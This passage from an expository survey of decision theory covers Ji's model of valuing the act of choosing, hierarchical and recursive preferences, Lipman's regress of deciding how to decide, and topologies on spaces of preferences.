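Both allocations have v + u = 10, and the highest u is 6, so the reference has value 10 − 6 = 4. Choosing the fair allocation is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and choosing the selfish one is worth 0. If we add a third allocation that gives each player 7, the highest v + u becomes 14 and the highest u becomes 7, so the reference has value 7. Choosing the new allocation is then worth 0, and choosing the fair one is worth −2. A dictator who cares only about the act of choosing would therefore remove the new allocation from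 his menu, although it is better for both players. Choosing it would let him be generous without giving anything up, so he could take no pride in the choice.

In earlier models of temptation, a person may remove an option because it would tempt him, or because he would feel guilty about refusing it. Neither explanation fits the dictator, who would happily choose 7 for each player and has no reason to regret it.

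Real dictators presumably care about money too, so in the extended model the total value of an act of choosing is m(x) + V(x, A), where m is the agent's utility for outcomes. Relativity becomes weaker, requiring only that each menu have some option that is as good to choose willingly as to receive with no alternative. Different one-option menus can now have different values.

If the dictator values each unit of his own money at ½, the fair allocation from the smaller menu is worth 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 + 0 = 3 he would get from being selfish. The larger menu's allocation of 7 each is worth 3.5 + 0 = 3.5. He is therefore indifferent between the two menus, and his pride is worth 2 units of money to him. If the new allocation gave each player 8, he would keep it.

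Ji shows that the extended formula includes many earlier models of temptation as special cases. Gul and Pesendorfer's own model is m plus a purely paternalistic V. This is mathematically correct but awkward to interpret. For a dieter in their model, the function that takes the place of v represents temptation and ranks cake above salad. If that function were Ji's ideal ranking, the dieter would think he should prefer cake. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji 2026) includes outcomes from the start, and its axioms separately identify the value the evaluator places on the outcome of a choice and on the preference the choice reveals.

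### Three tests without data

Ji proposes three ways to test the model but reports no data from any of them. One is to let the dictator privately choose his menu before he publicly divides the money. If he removes the allocation that is best for both players, that would be good evidence for the model. If he keeps it, he may still value the act of choosing, because choosing a menu is also an act of choosing and he might feel guilty about costing both players money.

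Another test would avoid this problem by assigning the menus. It would use a method from Douglas Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky (2024), in which people make choices and report the pride, guilt and other feelings they associate with each option. Economists then estimate welfare from both the choices and the reports. Bernheim and his colleagues have run such experiments to show that choices alone cannot reveal welfare when people care about the act of choosing, but they did not give anyone Ji's dictator problem. Ji's model predicts that some dictators will be better off choosing the fair allocation from the smaller menu than choosing 7 each from the larger one.

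In the remaining proposal, a recipient who cares only about his own money appoints his dictator. He knows that the dictator will choose between the fair and the selfish allocation, and he sees what each candidate chose earlier from an assigned menu. He should rank candidates who chose fair over selfish highest and those who chose selfish over fair lowest. Candidates who chose 7 for each player from the three-option menu, or who had only one option, should tie in the middle.

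Ji argues that this turns a desire for money into a preference over preferences, which makes all his axioms directly testable. However, the recipient would rank the candidates this way simply because their choices help him predict what they will do. Observing this ranking would therefore not show that anyone values the act of choosing for itself.

Ji cites some evidence for the attitudes he models. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in 2014 that people value the right to decide beyond its practical benefits, and in a 2006 study by Jason Dana and colleagues, people avoided opportunities to be generous. Neither study tests Relativity or the prediction that a dictator will remove the best allocation.

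### Halldén's brain surgery

The philosopher Sören Halldén proposed in 1980 that the value of preferring x to y is the difference in value between x and y. In his thought experiment, a patient prefers orange juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and water to petrol. Brain surgery will make him indifferent either between water and petrol or between the two juices, and he can choose which preference to keep. He would obviously keep the preference for water over petrol.

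Expected utility theory gives these differences a meaning. Suppose orange juice has utility 10, grape juice 9, water 6 and petrol −100. The difference between water and petrol is 106, but the difference between the juices is only 1. Equivalently, the patient prefers a coin toss between water and grape juice, which averages 7.5, to one between orange juice and petrol, which averages −45. Halldén's axiom says that preferring water to petrol is better than preferring orange to grape juice exactly when the patient prefers the first coin toss. Nils-Eric Sahlin reported empirical support for this link in 1981.

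Ji generalises the axiom by allowing menus of any size, letting the judge's ideal ranking differ from the chooser's actual preference, and replacing the rejected option with a reference. Halldén's version corresponds to pure libertarianism, in which the reference is the worst option. If everyone expects the patient to choose water over petrol, Ji's version with expected preferences gives that choice no value.

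The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Halldén's patient wants to keep his preference so that he won't drink petrol, which is a concern about outcomes. Ji's judge is deciding whether the patient deserves any credit for choosing water.

### Stopping at the second order

Although Ji starts with single choices, his model can also rank whole orderings, as Sen's metarankings do. Suppose the chooser will face one pair of options, picked at random from all possible pairs. To score an ordering, we add up the ideal values of the options it ranks higher in each pair. The references don't affect the ranking, since the random menu is the same for every ordering.

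We can apply this to Sen's three orderings for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the judge's ideal is Anna's other-regarding ordering, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst. Over the six pairs of outcomes, the other-regarding ordering scores 14, the assurance ordering 11 and the dilemma ordering 9. Ranking the orderings by score gives the moral metaranking Sen had in mind, derived here from a single ideal ranking of outcomes.

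The model takes the judge's ideal ranking and her references as given, so it cannot rank them. A paternalistic alcoholic, who feels guilty about every beer and never proud of choosing coffee, might wish he judged himself more kindly. That wish is a third-order preference, and no ranking of pairs (x, A) can express it.

Ji discusses a case in which this matters for policy. A mother knows that if she asks her son to clean his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. She should clean the room herself if she wants him to be happy now, but ask him if she thinks guilt will teach him responsibility. Even with complete data on his choices and feelings, she would still have to decide how much his guilt matters. The boy's father could not work out his son's feelings just by watching, either. He would take the refusal as a sign of pride if he thought the mother was trying to keep the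 boy happy, and as a sign of guilt if he thought she was trying to teach him responsibility.

A model with a third order could record what the mother is trying to do, which would help the father interpret what he sees. The mother would still have to decide whether making her son feel guilty is good for him.

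## Preferences of every order and the regress of deciding how to decide

The mother in Ji's example needs a third-order preference to decide how much her son's guilt should matter, and someone could ask whether that preference is a good one to have. Pivato's hierarchical model allows for such questions by giving an agent preferences of every order at once.

In the simplest version, each order of preference ranks only the preferences one order below. Pivato finds three faults with this version. The sequence of orders never ends. It includes preferences that the agent may be unable to have, such as discontinuous ones. It also separates tastes from outcomes, although a rational agent ranks her situation as a whole.

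### Ranking whole situations

The ranking in the Scott and Bob example fits in a small table:

| | Lagavulin (scotch) | Buffalo Trace (bourbon) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scott's taste** | 1st | 4th |
| **Bob's taste** | 3rd | 2nd |

Scott's taste is better with scotch (1st against 3rd) and Bob's with bourbon (2nd against 4th), so a second-order preference has to rank pairs of a drink and a taste.

The same thing happens one order up. Suppose she could become a snob, who thinks loving scotch is better than loving bourbon, whatever she is drinking. Snobbery would make her proud if she had Scott's taste and ashamed if she had Bob's, so she can't judge it without knowing her taste, and perhaps her drink as well. A third-order preference therefore has to rank triples, each consisting of a drink, a taste and a ranking of drink-taste pairs.

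Let X be the set of outcomes, R(S) the set of all preference orders on a set S, and A × B the set of all pairs with one member from A and one from B. The first three levels are

P₁ = R(X),

P₂ = R(X × P₁),

P₃ = R(X × P₁ × P₂),

and each later level ranks the combinations of an outcome with one preference from every level below. To leave out impossible preferences, the modeller can let R(S) contain only the feasible orders on S, such as the continuous ones.

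These levels grow even faster than those of the naive ladder. With two drinks and complete orders, the numbers of possible preferences are:

| Order | Naive ladder | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 13 | 4,683 |
| Third | 526,858,348,381 | a number with over 100,000 digits |

A full description of an agent is now an endless list, (≻₁, ≻₂, ≻₃, …), with one preference from each level.

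### Coherence and choice

Some of these lists make little sense. An agent might prefer scotch to bourbon, yet think that as a scotch lover she would be better off with the bourbon. Marcus Pivato (2025), in *Three related papers on autonomy, recursive preferences, and continuous preferences*, announced a working paper that introduces concepts of internal coherence and rational choice for both the hierarchical and the recursive model, and studies how the two models are related. Even a very simple coherence condition has consequences worth working out:

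x ≻₁ y exactly when (x, ≻₁) ≻₂ (y, ≻₁).

When she holds her taste fixed, her second-order preference ≻₂ ranks drinks the way her taste does. The same condition applies one order up, so when she holds ≻₂ fixed, her third-order preference ≻₃ ranks triples containing ≻₂ the way ≻₂ ranks pairs.

Both tastes in the whisky table satisfy this condition, since scotch ranks higher in Scott's row and bourbon ranks higher in Bob's. The second-order preference therefore doesn't determine which taste the agent has. Other second-order preferences rule out both tastes. For example, a contrarian who thinks getting the drink one dislikes builds character would reverse each row, so neither taste would cohere with his view.

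In some models of games, the options at one level reappear among the options at the next, so consistency only requires the two rankings to agree about those options. Pivato points out that this simpler kind of consistency is unavailable in his framework. A drink on its own is not a drink-taste pair, so we have to decide which taste to attach to it before we can compare the two rankings.

On the naive ladder, a rational agent picks the best taste and then the best drink according to that taste. If she ranks pairs of tastes and drinks instead, she can pick the best available pair. She becomes a scotch lover and pours the Lagavulin if both bottles are available, and acquires Bob's taste if there is only bourbon.

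This works only if she will follow her own plan. Suppose an ascetic thinks the best life is to crave cigarettes and refuse them. He cultivates the craving, and then smokes because he now prefers smoking. To prevent this, we could require coherence for every taste the agent might acquire, not just the one she has. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, imposes such a condition on a person's successive selves, so that the later self does what the earlier one intended.

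However, the stronger condition excludes anyone who thinks that some tastes are bad guides, such as a mother who believes her addicted son is better off without the drug even while he craves it. Jeffrey's smoker is easier to accommodate, because she respects whichever preference she has but would rather have the other one.

If there are preferences of every order, there is no highest order from which to start choosing. We can still test a complete list (x, ≻₁, ≻₂, …) for stability. The list is stable if x is best according to ≻₁, the pair (x, ≻₁) is best according to ≻₂, the triple (x, ≻₁, ≻₂) is best according to ≻₃, and so on. This test applies only to a choice already made and doesn't provide a procedure for making one.

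In the recursive model, a single type replaces the whole list. Pivato finds a type's first-order preference by holding the type fixed and looking at how it ranks the outcomes. Finding its second-order preference is harder, because two types can share a taste but differ in their higher-order preferences. Suppose a type ranks being a proud scotch lover above being a bourbon lover, and being a bourbon lover above being an ashamed scotch lover, with the same drink in all three cases. This type has no single ranking of loving scotch against loving bourbon, so the cautious course is to leave the two tastes unranked. Converting a type into a list of preferences of each order can therefore turn a complete ranking into an incomplete one.

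### Deciding how to decide

Economists had met a similar regress in the theory of bounded rationality, which studies people for whom thinking takes time and effort. Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that expected utility theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Letting the person first weigh the effort of calculating against its benefits adds another calculation, which may be harder than the original one.

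Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of a man who can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He can see the number, so in one sense he knows everything relevant, but he can't tell by looking whether it is prime.

Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × 200 = $140. If he knew the answer, he would make the right choice every time and get 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = $170 on average, so he should work it out if that costs less than $30. Now suppose he isn't sure of the cost, and thinks it equally likely to be $10 or $60. Adding a friend who will tell him the cost for $5, he has three plans:

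| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Gamble without calculating | $140 |
| Calculate, whatever it costs | 170 − 35 = $135 |
| Pay the friend, then calculate only if it costs $10 | ½(160) + ½(140) − 5 = $145 |

The best plan is a procedure for choosing a procedure. The man may also wonder whether his friend is reliable, and whether it is worth finding out.

Lipman represents the man's ignorance by letting him consider states of the world that are logically impossible, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The number is either prime or not, but the man treats both as possible, and calculating eliminates one. The model starts with a set of actions, D₀, and a set of states, S₀, that represents his uncertainty about those actions. The next set, D₁, contains the actions plus every procedure for learning about S₀ before acting. These procedures bring new uncertainty, S₁, about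 things like the time and effort they take. D₂ adds the procedures for learning about S₁, and so on. Lipman requires only that new options leave the man's view of the old ones unchanged.

Lipman then looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options that the next step would not enlarge. At a fixed point, the model represents all the man's uncertainty about each option, and every way he has of reducing that uncertainty is already an option. The economist goes through the levels to find the right model, but the man doesn't need to and just picks the option that looks best to him.

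### Climbing past infinity

All the finite levels together do not, in general, make a fixed point. A counterexample is the procedure in which the man asks one question about S₀, then one about S₁, then one about S₂, and so on for as long as he keeps thinking. This procedure isn't in any finite level D₁, D₂, …, because it always goes on to a question about a higher level. But he could clearly follow it once all the finite levels are put together.

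Lipman resolves the regress by repeatedly adding the missing procedures, the uncertainty about them, the procedures for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. He numbers the steps with the *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, and proves that the process always reaches a fixed point if continued far enough.

The reason is easiest to see if each calculation outputs a finite string of text and uses information from at most countably many levels, meaning no more levels than there are whole numbers. Any one procedure then involves only countably many possible calculations, so it draws on countably many levels in total. If the levels continue up to the first uncountable ordinal, any countable collection of lower levels lies entirely below some level before the top. Every procedure therefore uses only levels below some level before the top, and the economist has already included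 it. If the outputs are more varied, he needs a longer sequence of levels, but one always exists.

The proof needs a limit on how many levels one calculation can use. If every way of sorting the states counted as a calculation, then by Cantor's argument there would be more calculations than states, and the states could not represent the man's uncertainty about all his procedures. Lipman's limit can be a very large infinite number, so it is not a demanding assumption.

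The finite levels are enough under stricter assumptions, for example if each calculation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many levels, and the number of steps in a procedure is bounded. Lipman compares his model with the hierarchies of beliefs that Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built for games in 1985, which also need only the finite levels. The probability of an infinite sequence of events is the limit of the probabilities of its finite beginnings, so the finite levels determine it. But a person's opinion of an endless inquiry need not be the limit of their opinions of shorter ones. They may think that each extra question is worthwhile and still think it foolish never to stop. Pivato's universal space also relies on a continuity property, which lets him take the limit of an ordinary sequence of levels.

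Lipman concludes that economists can consistently assume that people with limited rationality use the best decision procedure, as long as "best" means best as those people see it. He asks what else could lead someone to choose an option other than the one they think is best. One possible answer is Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who thinks it best not to take the drug but takes it because of his craving. Lipman could reply that the drug must look best to the addict when he takes it, but that would make it hard to state Frankfurt's distinction between the willing and the unwilling addict.

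The theorem also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point for a particular person. It takes as given how the options look to someone before he starts thinking, and Lipman considers explaining this an important and difficult problem. Even the layout of a problem may matter. In a game with 45,000 strategies, a player will probably notice that one strategy is always better than another if the two are listed next to each other, but he may miss it if they are 20,000 rows apart. No procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some uncertainty always remains.

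### Vassilakis and the smallest solution

Spyros Vassilakis, who refereed Lipman's paper, suggested explaining the regress as a search for a fixed point. He had already developed a general theory of such constructions in 1989. According to Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025), in *Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point*, Spyros Vassilakis and Lipman each gave sufficient conditions for a *universal choice space*, which contains the choices at every level of the regress. In 1991 Vassilakis showed how to obtain such a space as the minimal fixed point of a *functor*, a rule that turns each space into a new space and each map between spaces into a map between the new ones, while preserving the composition of maps. The construction must therefore track both what each level contains and how the levels fit inside one another.

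"Minimal" is important because a regress can have more than one fixed point. Suppose a procedure is either an action or a check followed by another procedure. The minimal fixed point is the smallest set that fits this description, and it contains the procedures that reach an action after some finite number of checks, possibly zero. A larger set also fits. It adds one procedure, checking forever and never acting, which qualifies because it is a check followed by itself. Lipman's procedures may go on forever, although he says his results also hold if each has a bounded number of steps.

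Arvanitis and his colleagues distinguish a universal choice space, which can include what an agent computes and does at each level, from a *universal preference space*, which describes only her preferences at each level. Pivato's ladder is a structure of preferences, so even a complete ladder would not include the steps by which an agent arrived at them.

### Where the preferences come from

An infinite hierarchy of preferences describes what a person prefers at every order, but it doesn't explain why she has those preferences and not others, because any taste, however she came by it, can be endorsed at every higher order. For example, a woman who prefers scotch could have a second-order preference that ranks every situation in which she keeps this taste above every other situation, orders those situations by how much she likes the drink in each, and treats all the rest as equally bad. Her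 third-order preference could treat her second-order preference the same way, and so on for every higher order. Each preference would then cohere with the one below it, and being just as she is, with a glass of scotch, would come first at every level. A bourbon lover could have a hierarchy built the same way, and so could Frankfurt's willing addict.

Her approval at every order doesn't show why she should have this ladder of preferences rather than the bourbon lover's, because he approves of his just as thoroughly. She might answer that no one could ask for more than approval at every order, and perhaps that is right if the question is only whether she is at peace with her tastes.

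Lipman's man can discover that his first impression was wrong, because whether his number is prime doesn't depend on his opinion. His impressions are unexplained starting points, as the scotch lover's preferences are, but he can correct them by calculation. To correct her preferences in the same way, she would need a standard that was not itself one of her preferences, and her hierarchy of preferences doesn't contain one.

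Hayashi sees Pivato's project as mainly a methodological study of whether an infinite hierarchy of preferences exists and is well defined. He also accepts that in a model where people form their preferences over time and keep to their plans, some initial preference must ultimately determine everything else. Pivato measures an agent's autonomy by the range of preferences theoretically available to her. This is a reasonable measure of how much she could choose, but it leaves out how she came to have her initial preferences. Suppose one smoker reached her hierarchy of preferences through years of reflection, and another got an identical one from a health campaign. The hierarchical model does not represent when or why preferences form, so it describes both women the same way.

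## Turning a set of preferences into a space

Pivato and Vassilakis both describe endless hierarchies by taking limits, which only makes sense if preferences can be near to or far from one another. It is easy to say when two amounts of sugar are close, but harder to say when two rankings of amounts of sugar are, because each ranking involves infinitely many comparisons.

### A preference as a region in a square

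Suppose the outcomes are amounts of sugar from 0 to 1 spoonful. A pair of amounts (x, y) is a point in a square, and we can draw an agent's preference by shading every point where x is not worse than y. If her preference is continuous, the shaded region is closed. In the same way, a continuous preference on any space X is a closed subset of X × X, which is a single point in the hyperspace of X × X. If X has a metric, the distance between two preferences is the Hausdorff distance between their regions.

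Suppose two agents rank amounts by how close they are to an ideal amount, 0.5 for her and 0.6 for him. We can take the distance between two points of the square to be the larger of the differences in their coordinates. Her region contains (0, 1) because she is indifferent between 0 and 1, but his doesn't because he prefers 1. The nearest point in his region is (0.2, 1), since 0.2 and 1 are both 0.4 away from his ideal. That point is 0.2 away from (0, 1), and no point of either region is farther than 0.2 from the other region, so the distance between the two preferences is 0.2.

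That is twice the distance between their ideals. Pivato proves that it is never more than twice, provided that any two outcomes have another outcome halfway between them. Without this condition, a small change in an agent's ideal can change its preferences a lot. Suppose a café serves coffee only with 0, 1, or anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 spoonfuls of sugar. An agent whose ideal is just below 0.5 prefers 0 to 1, and one whose ideal is just above 0.5 prefers 1 to 0. The café offers no other amounts near 0 or 1, so the distance between the two preferences is at least 0.4, however close the ideals are.

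Gérard Debreu proposed measuring preferences this way in 1967, for use in general equilibrium theory, and Werner Hildenbrand generalised the idea in 1970 under the name *closed convergence*. If X is compact but has no metric, the *Vietoris topology* can be used instead. In this topology, a closed set is near K if it lies inside some chosen open set around K and intersects each of finitely many open sets that K intersects. When X has a metric, the Hausdorff distance gives the same topology.

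A weaker definition of continuity requires only that, for each outcome, the sets of better and worse outcomes are open. Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, notes that this is equivalent to the stronger definition for complete preferences but not for incomplete ones. For example, suppose an agent prefers a city job to a country job, except that she can't compare them when both have the same commute of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … hours. If we fix one job's commute, she can't compare the jobs for at most one value of the other's, so she meets the weaker condition. But she prefers the city job when neither job has a commute, and there are pairs of jobs arbitrarily close to that pair that she can't compare. Her preference therefore isn't continuous in the stronger sense, and no closed region represents it.

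### A limit that is not transitive

Economists normally want a space of complete and transitive preferences, but some sequences of these have no complete and transitive limit. Suppose a student's exam score is a number from 0 to 1, and she cares only about passing. The pass mark is 1/2, but the marking is imprecise. She is certain to fail with a score of 1/2 − w or less and to pass with 1/2 + w or more. In between, her chance of passing rises linearly from 0 to 1. Her utility for a score is her chance of passing, so if w is 0.1, a score of 0.55 has utility 0.75.

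As the marking becomes more precise, w shrinks towards 0 and her utility climbs more steeply around 1/2. For every w, she is indifferent between 1/2 + w and 1, because she passes with either. These pairs approach the pair of 1/2 and 1, and the limit of her preferences is a closed set, so in the limit she is indifferent between 1/2 and 1. She is also indifferent between 1/2 − w and 0 for every w, so in the limit she is indifferent between 1/2 and 0 too. The limit also makes her indifferent between 1/2 and every other score. But she prefers 1 to 0 for every w, and she still does in the limit. She is therefore indifferent between 0 and 1/2, and between 1/2 and 1, but not between 0 and 1.

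The example depends on the flat parts of her utility function. If her utility rose everywhere, even slightly, every function in the sequence would represent the same preference, that a higher score is always better. With the flat parts, the preferences change along the sequence, and their Hausdorff distance from the limit is exactly w when w is 1/4 or less.

Declaring that a score of 1/2 is a pass does not avoid the problem, because the resulting preference is complete and transitive but not continuous. The student is indifferent between 0 and every score below 1/2, but prefers 1/2 to 0. Adding the missing ties would close her region but bring back the original problem. So the complete, transitive and continuous preferences over scores do not form a compact space.

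### Partial orders on part of a space

Marcus Pivato's working paper *Compact Spaces of Continuous Preferences* solves this problem by admitting more preferences. The strict part of the student's limit is a continuous strict partial order in which every score above 1/2 beats every score below 1/2 and nothing else is ranked. Ties and gaps in such an order don't have to be transitive, as in the example of the 1,000 cups of coffee.

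Limits of continuous strict partial orders are strict partial orders. Suppose the limit ranks x above y and y above z. Then every order far enough along the sequence ranks everything near x above everything near y, and everything near y above everything near z. These orders are transitive, so they rank everything near x above everything near z, and the limit must rank x above z. This argument fails for ties, because x and y can tie in the limit even if they don't tie in any order in the sequence.

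Pivato also presents the same space in terms of complete relations. The *dual* of a strict partial order ≻ is the relation ⪰ in which x ⪰ y exactly when y ≻ x is false. The dual is *quasitransitive*, meaning its strict part is transitive but its ties need not be. The student's partial order does not rank 1/2 against any other score, so its dual ties 1/2 with all of them. Each strict partial order has exactly one dual, and nearby orders have nearby duals, so a theorem about one kind of relation translates into a theorem about the other.

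The drawback is that a strict partial order does not record whether an agent is indifferent between coffee and tea or cannot compare them. How she ranks a slightly better coffee against tea may still reveal which is the case.

Pivato also lets a preference cover only part of X. A *local* strict partial order consists of a nonempty closed subset Y of X and a strict partial order on Y. The order only has to be continuous within Y. For example, an agent who insists on exactly one gram of sugar has a discontinuous preference over all amounts. If her preference covers only one gram and two grams, it is continuous, because Y contains no other amounts close to either.

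The agent's preference does not cover outcomes outside Y at all, which is different from covering them but leaving them unranked. With two outcomes, a and b, there are five local strict partial orders. One covers only a, one covers only b, and three cover both (a ≻ b, b ≻ a, and neither ranked above the other). With three outcomes there are 31, of which 3 cover one outcome, 9 cover two, and 19 cover all three.

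The space of local strict partial orders inherits several properties from X:

| If X is … | then the space of preferences is … |
|---|---|
| compact and Hausdorff | compact and Hausdorff |
| compact and metrizable | compact and metrizable |
| compact, metrizable and connected | compact, metrizable and connected |
| finite | finite, with every preference isolated |

In a *Hausdorff* space, any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, so a sequence cannot have two limits. A space is *metrizable* if its topology comes from a distance function, and *connected* if it cannot be split into two separate open pieces. Pivato remarks that most preference spaces in the literature have none of these properties.

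An agent who always prefers more sugar illustrates connectedness, because her preference can turn into its opposite without a jump by passing through incomplete orders. If she can't taste differences of δ or less, she ranks x above y only if x exceeds y by more than δ. This new preference is at distance δ/2 from the old one, so a small loss of sensitivity is a small change in preference. As δ rises from 0 to 1, she ranks fewer pairs, until she ranks none. We can then lower δ back to 0 with the ranking reversed, until she always prefers less sugar.

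However, agents with nearby preferences may not make similar choices. For every w above 0, the student would reject a score of 1/2 if she could have 1 instead. In the limit, no score beats 1/2, so it is as acceptable as any other score. Although a limit can add an unbeaten option in this way, it cannot remove one. If each preference in a sequence leaves some option unbeaten, and these options approach x, then x is also unbeaten in the limit. If some option did beat x, it would also beat the unbeaten options near x far enough along the sequence, which is a contradiction.

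### Carrying a preference to another space

In a model with preferences of several orders, we often need to turn a preference over one set of things into a preference over another. For example, we might know how an agent ranks drinker-drink pairs and want to know what that implies about drinks alone. Pivato does this with a *forward image*. Suppose a map φ sends each outcome in X to a point in another space, X′, and let Y be a subset of X. The forward image is a ranking of the points that φ reaches from Y. One point ranks above another exactly when every outcome in Y that φ sends to the first is better than every outcome in Y that φ sends to the second.

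In the Scott and Bob example, the best of the four pairs was Scott with scotch, followed by Bob with bourbon, Bob with scotch and Scott with bourbon. Here are the forward images of this ranking under three different maps:

| What the map keeps | First point | Second point | Forward image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drink | Scotch (1st, 3rd) | Bourbon (2nd, 4th) | Unranked |
| The taste | Scott's (1st, 4th) | Bob's (2nd, 3rd) | Unranked |
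| Whether the drink suits the taste | Suits it (1st, 2nd) | Doesn't suit it (3rd, 4th) | Suits it ≻ doesn't suit it |

Scotch doesn't beat bourbon, because the 3rd-ranked pair has scotch and the 2nd-ranked pair has bourbon. Bourbon doesn't beat scotch either, because the 1st-ranked pair has scotch. If one winning comparison were enough, each drink would beat the other, so the forward image ranks two points only when all the comparisons go the same way. Under the dual relations, by contrast, one point is at least as good as another if *some* outcome that maps to it is at least as good as *some* outcome that maps to the other, so scotch and bourbon tie.

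Forward images discard information. The agent thinks Scott with his scotch is better off than Bob with his bourbon, but an agent who ranked those two pairs the other way round would have the same three forward images.

They also explain why Pivato needs local orders. Suppose an agent ranks only two amounts of sugar, 0 and 1, and prefers 1. If φ places these amounts in the full range from 0 to 1, it maps nothing to the amounts in between. If we extended her preference to the whole range and left those other amounts unranked, it would not be continuous, because she would prefer 1 to 0 but not 0.999 to 0. The forward image avoids this problem because it covers only 0 and 1.

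If φ is continuous and X and X′ are compact Hausdorff spaces, nearby preferences have nearby forward images. If φ maps X onto X′, every local strict partial order on X′ is the forward image of one on X. Taking forward images under two maps in turn gives the same result as taking the forward image under their composition, so the construction is a functor. This functor also preserves limits of chains of spaces, which Pivato uses to build his universal structure.

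### Starting from utility functions

Economists usually change a utility function slightly, rather than varying a closed set of pairs directly, and check whether a model's predictions also change only slightly. Schenone (2021), in *Final topology for preference spaces*, gives an example from consumer theory. A consumer's elasticity of substitution measures how readily she replaces one good with another. In a standard family of utility functions, as this elasticity approaches 1, her utility function approaches that of a consumer who always spends a fixed share of her budget on each good. Concluding that the two consumers will spend their money in nearly the same way assumes that preferences get close whenever utility functions do. Whether this holds depends on the topology.

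Schenone (2025), in *Final Topology for Preference Spaces*, therefore looks for a topology in which a model is continuous in preferences exactly when it is continuous in utilities, whatever the model predicts. A set of preferences must then be open exactly when the set of all utility functions that represent them is open. Utility functions converge if their values converge at each outcome. This defines the *final topology*, which doesn't require a topology on the outcomes. To get a neighbourhood of a preference, we choose finitely many of its strict comparisons and take every preference that shares them.

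In the exam example, the student's utility functions converge to a function that is 0 below 1/2, 1/2 at 1/2, and 1 above. This function represents a complete and transitive preference that ranks a borderline score above a fail and below a pass. So the final topology allows the kind of limit that closed convergence rules out.

Unfortunately, defining convergence through utility functions also allows other limits. If we keep halving a utility function, it still represents the same preference but approaches the constant function 0, which represents total indifference. A sequence that repeats one preference forever therefore converges to total indifference as well as to that preference. The student's preferences also converge both to total indifference and to the preference that counts a borderline score as a pass. With closed convergence, the repeated preference converges only to itself, so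 a model can be continuous in preferences and still jump when a utility function becomes flat.

Limits become unique in the final topology if we allow only preferences without ties. But then no continuous path leads from one preference to a different one, because the agent would have to be indifferent somewhere between preferring x to y and preferring y to x. In the working version, Schenone concludes that each strict preference is isolated, with no others close to it. This is true if there are finitely many outcomes. It is false if there are infinitely many, because for any finite list of comparisons, we can swap two outcomes that are not on the list and get a different strict preference that agrees with the original on the whole list.

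Schenone restores unique limits while still allowing ties by fixing a topology on the outcomes and restricting the preferences to those that are continuous and *locally strict*. Locally strict means that any tied pair has pairs arbitrarily close to it that are not tied. The published proof also requires a third outcome strictly between any two that are not tied. These conditions exclude the student's preferences, because she is indifferent among all the scores with which she is certain to pass.

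Without a topology on the outcomes, the final topology would not help a self-referring model include a type for every preference. Each preference in Cantor's argument has a utility function that equals 1 on the top-ranked set of types and 0 elsewhere, so the model would still have to include all of these preferences.

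## Types that rank types in Pivato's recursive model

Once preferences form a compact space, a modeller can let types rank one another directly, without first building a ladder of orders. A *recursive preference structure*, as Pivato defines it, consists of:

- a compact Hausdorff space X of outcomes
- a compact Hausdorff space T of types
- a continuous map φ that gives each type t a local continuous strict partial order, ≻ₜ, over T × X, the space of all type-outcome pairs

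If (t₁, x₁) ≻ₜ (t₂, x₂), an agent of type t would rather be type t₁ with outcome x₁ than type t₂ with outcome x₂. Because φ is continuous, agents of similar types have similar preferences.

### Pairs that nothing beats

In this model the agent's type is part of what she chooses, so we have to decide which type's preferences to judge the choice by. Pivato uses those of the type the agent ends up with. A pair (t, x) is *recursively optimal* if ≻ₜ covers it and ranks no other pair above it.

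One of Pivato's examples has two types, t and s, and two outcomes, x and y. We can illustrate it by letting t be a violinist, s a cellist, x getting a place in an orchestra, and y not getting one.

| Rank | Violinist (t) | Cellist (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Violinist with a place | Cellist with a place |
| 2nd | Cellist with a place | Violinist with a place |
| 3rd | Cellist without a place | Violinist without a place |
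| 4th | Violinist without a place | Cellist without a place |

Each musician would most like to remain herself and get a place. If she can't get one, she would rather play the other instrument, perhaps because she thinks rejection would hurt less then.

The pairs (t, x) and (s, x) are both recursively optimal because the violinist ranks (t, x) first and the cellist ranks (s, x) first. By definition, an agent at a recursive optimum ranks no other pair above her own, so a violinist or cellist who could choose her type would keep the one she has. The model has no further ranking for choosing between the two pairs.

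Now suppose the orchestra is full, so that y is the only outcome. As a violinist she would rather be a cellist, and as a cellist she would rather be a violinist. Neither (t, y) nor (s, y) is recursively optimal, so no optimum exists. If she could change her type whenever she liked, she would switch back and forth forever.

Each ranking still has a best pair, because a continuous strict partial order on a compact space always leaves some point unbeaten. If every point were beaten, the space would be a union of open sets, each containing everything that some particular point beats. By compactness, finitely many of these sets would cover the space. But at least one of the finitely many points that define them is unbeaten by the others, so none of the sets contains it, which is a contradiction. The musicians' problem is that each one's best pair contains the other type.

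An optimum can also fail to exist because the agents' preferences do not cover their own situations. With two types and one outcome, each type can have any of five local strict partial orders, so there are 25 structures. A type forms an optimum with the outcome under three of these orders, in which it ranks itself first, leaves the two types unranked, or covers only itself. Nine structures therefore have two optima, 12 have one and four have none.

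### Ideal points

Pivato gives a sufficient condition for an optimum in structures where each type t has an *ideal point*, a type-outcome pair γ(t). An agent of type t ranks all pairs by how close they are to γ(t). T and X must be compact, connected and locally connected metric spaces, such as intervals, discs or circles, and any two pairs must have another pair halfway between them. If γ is also continuous, the preferences vary continuously with the type.

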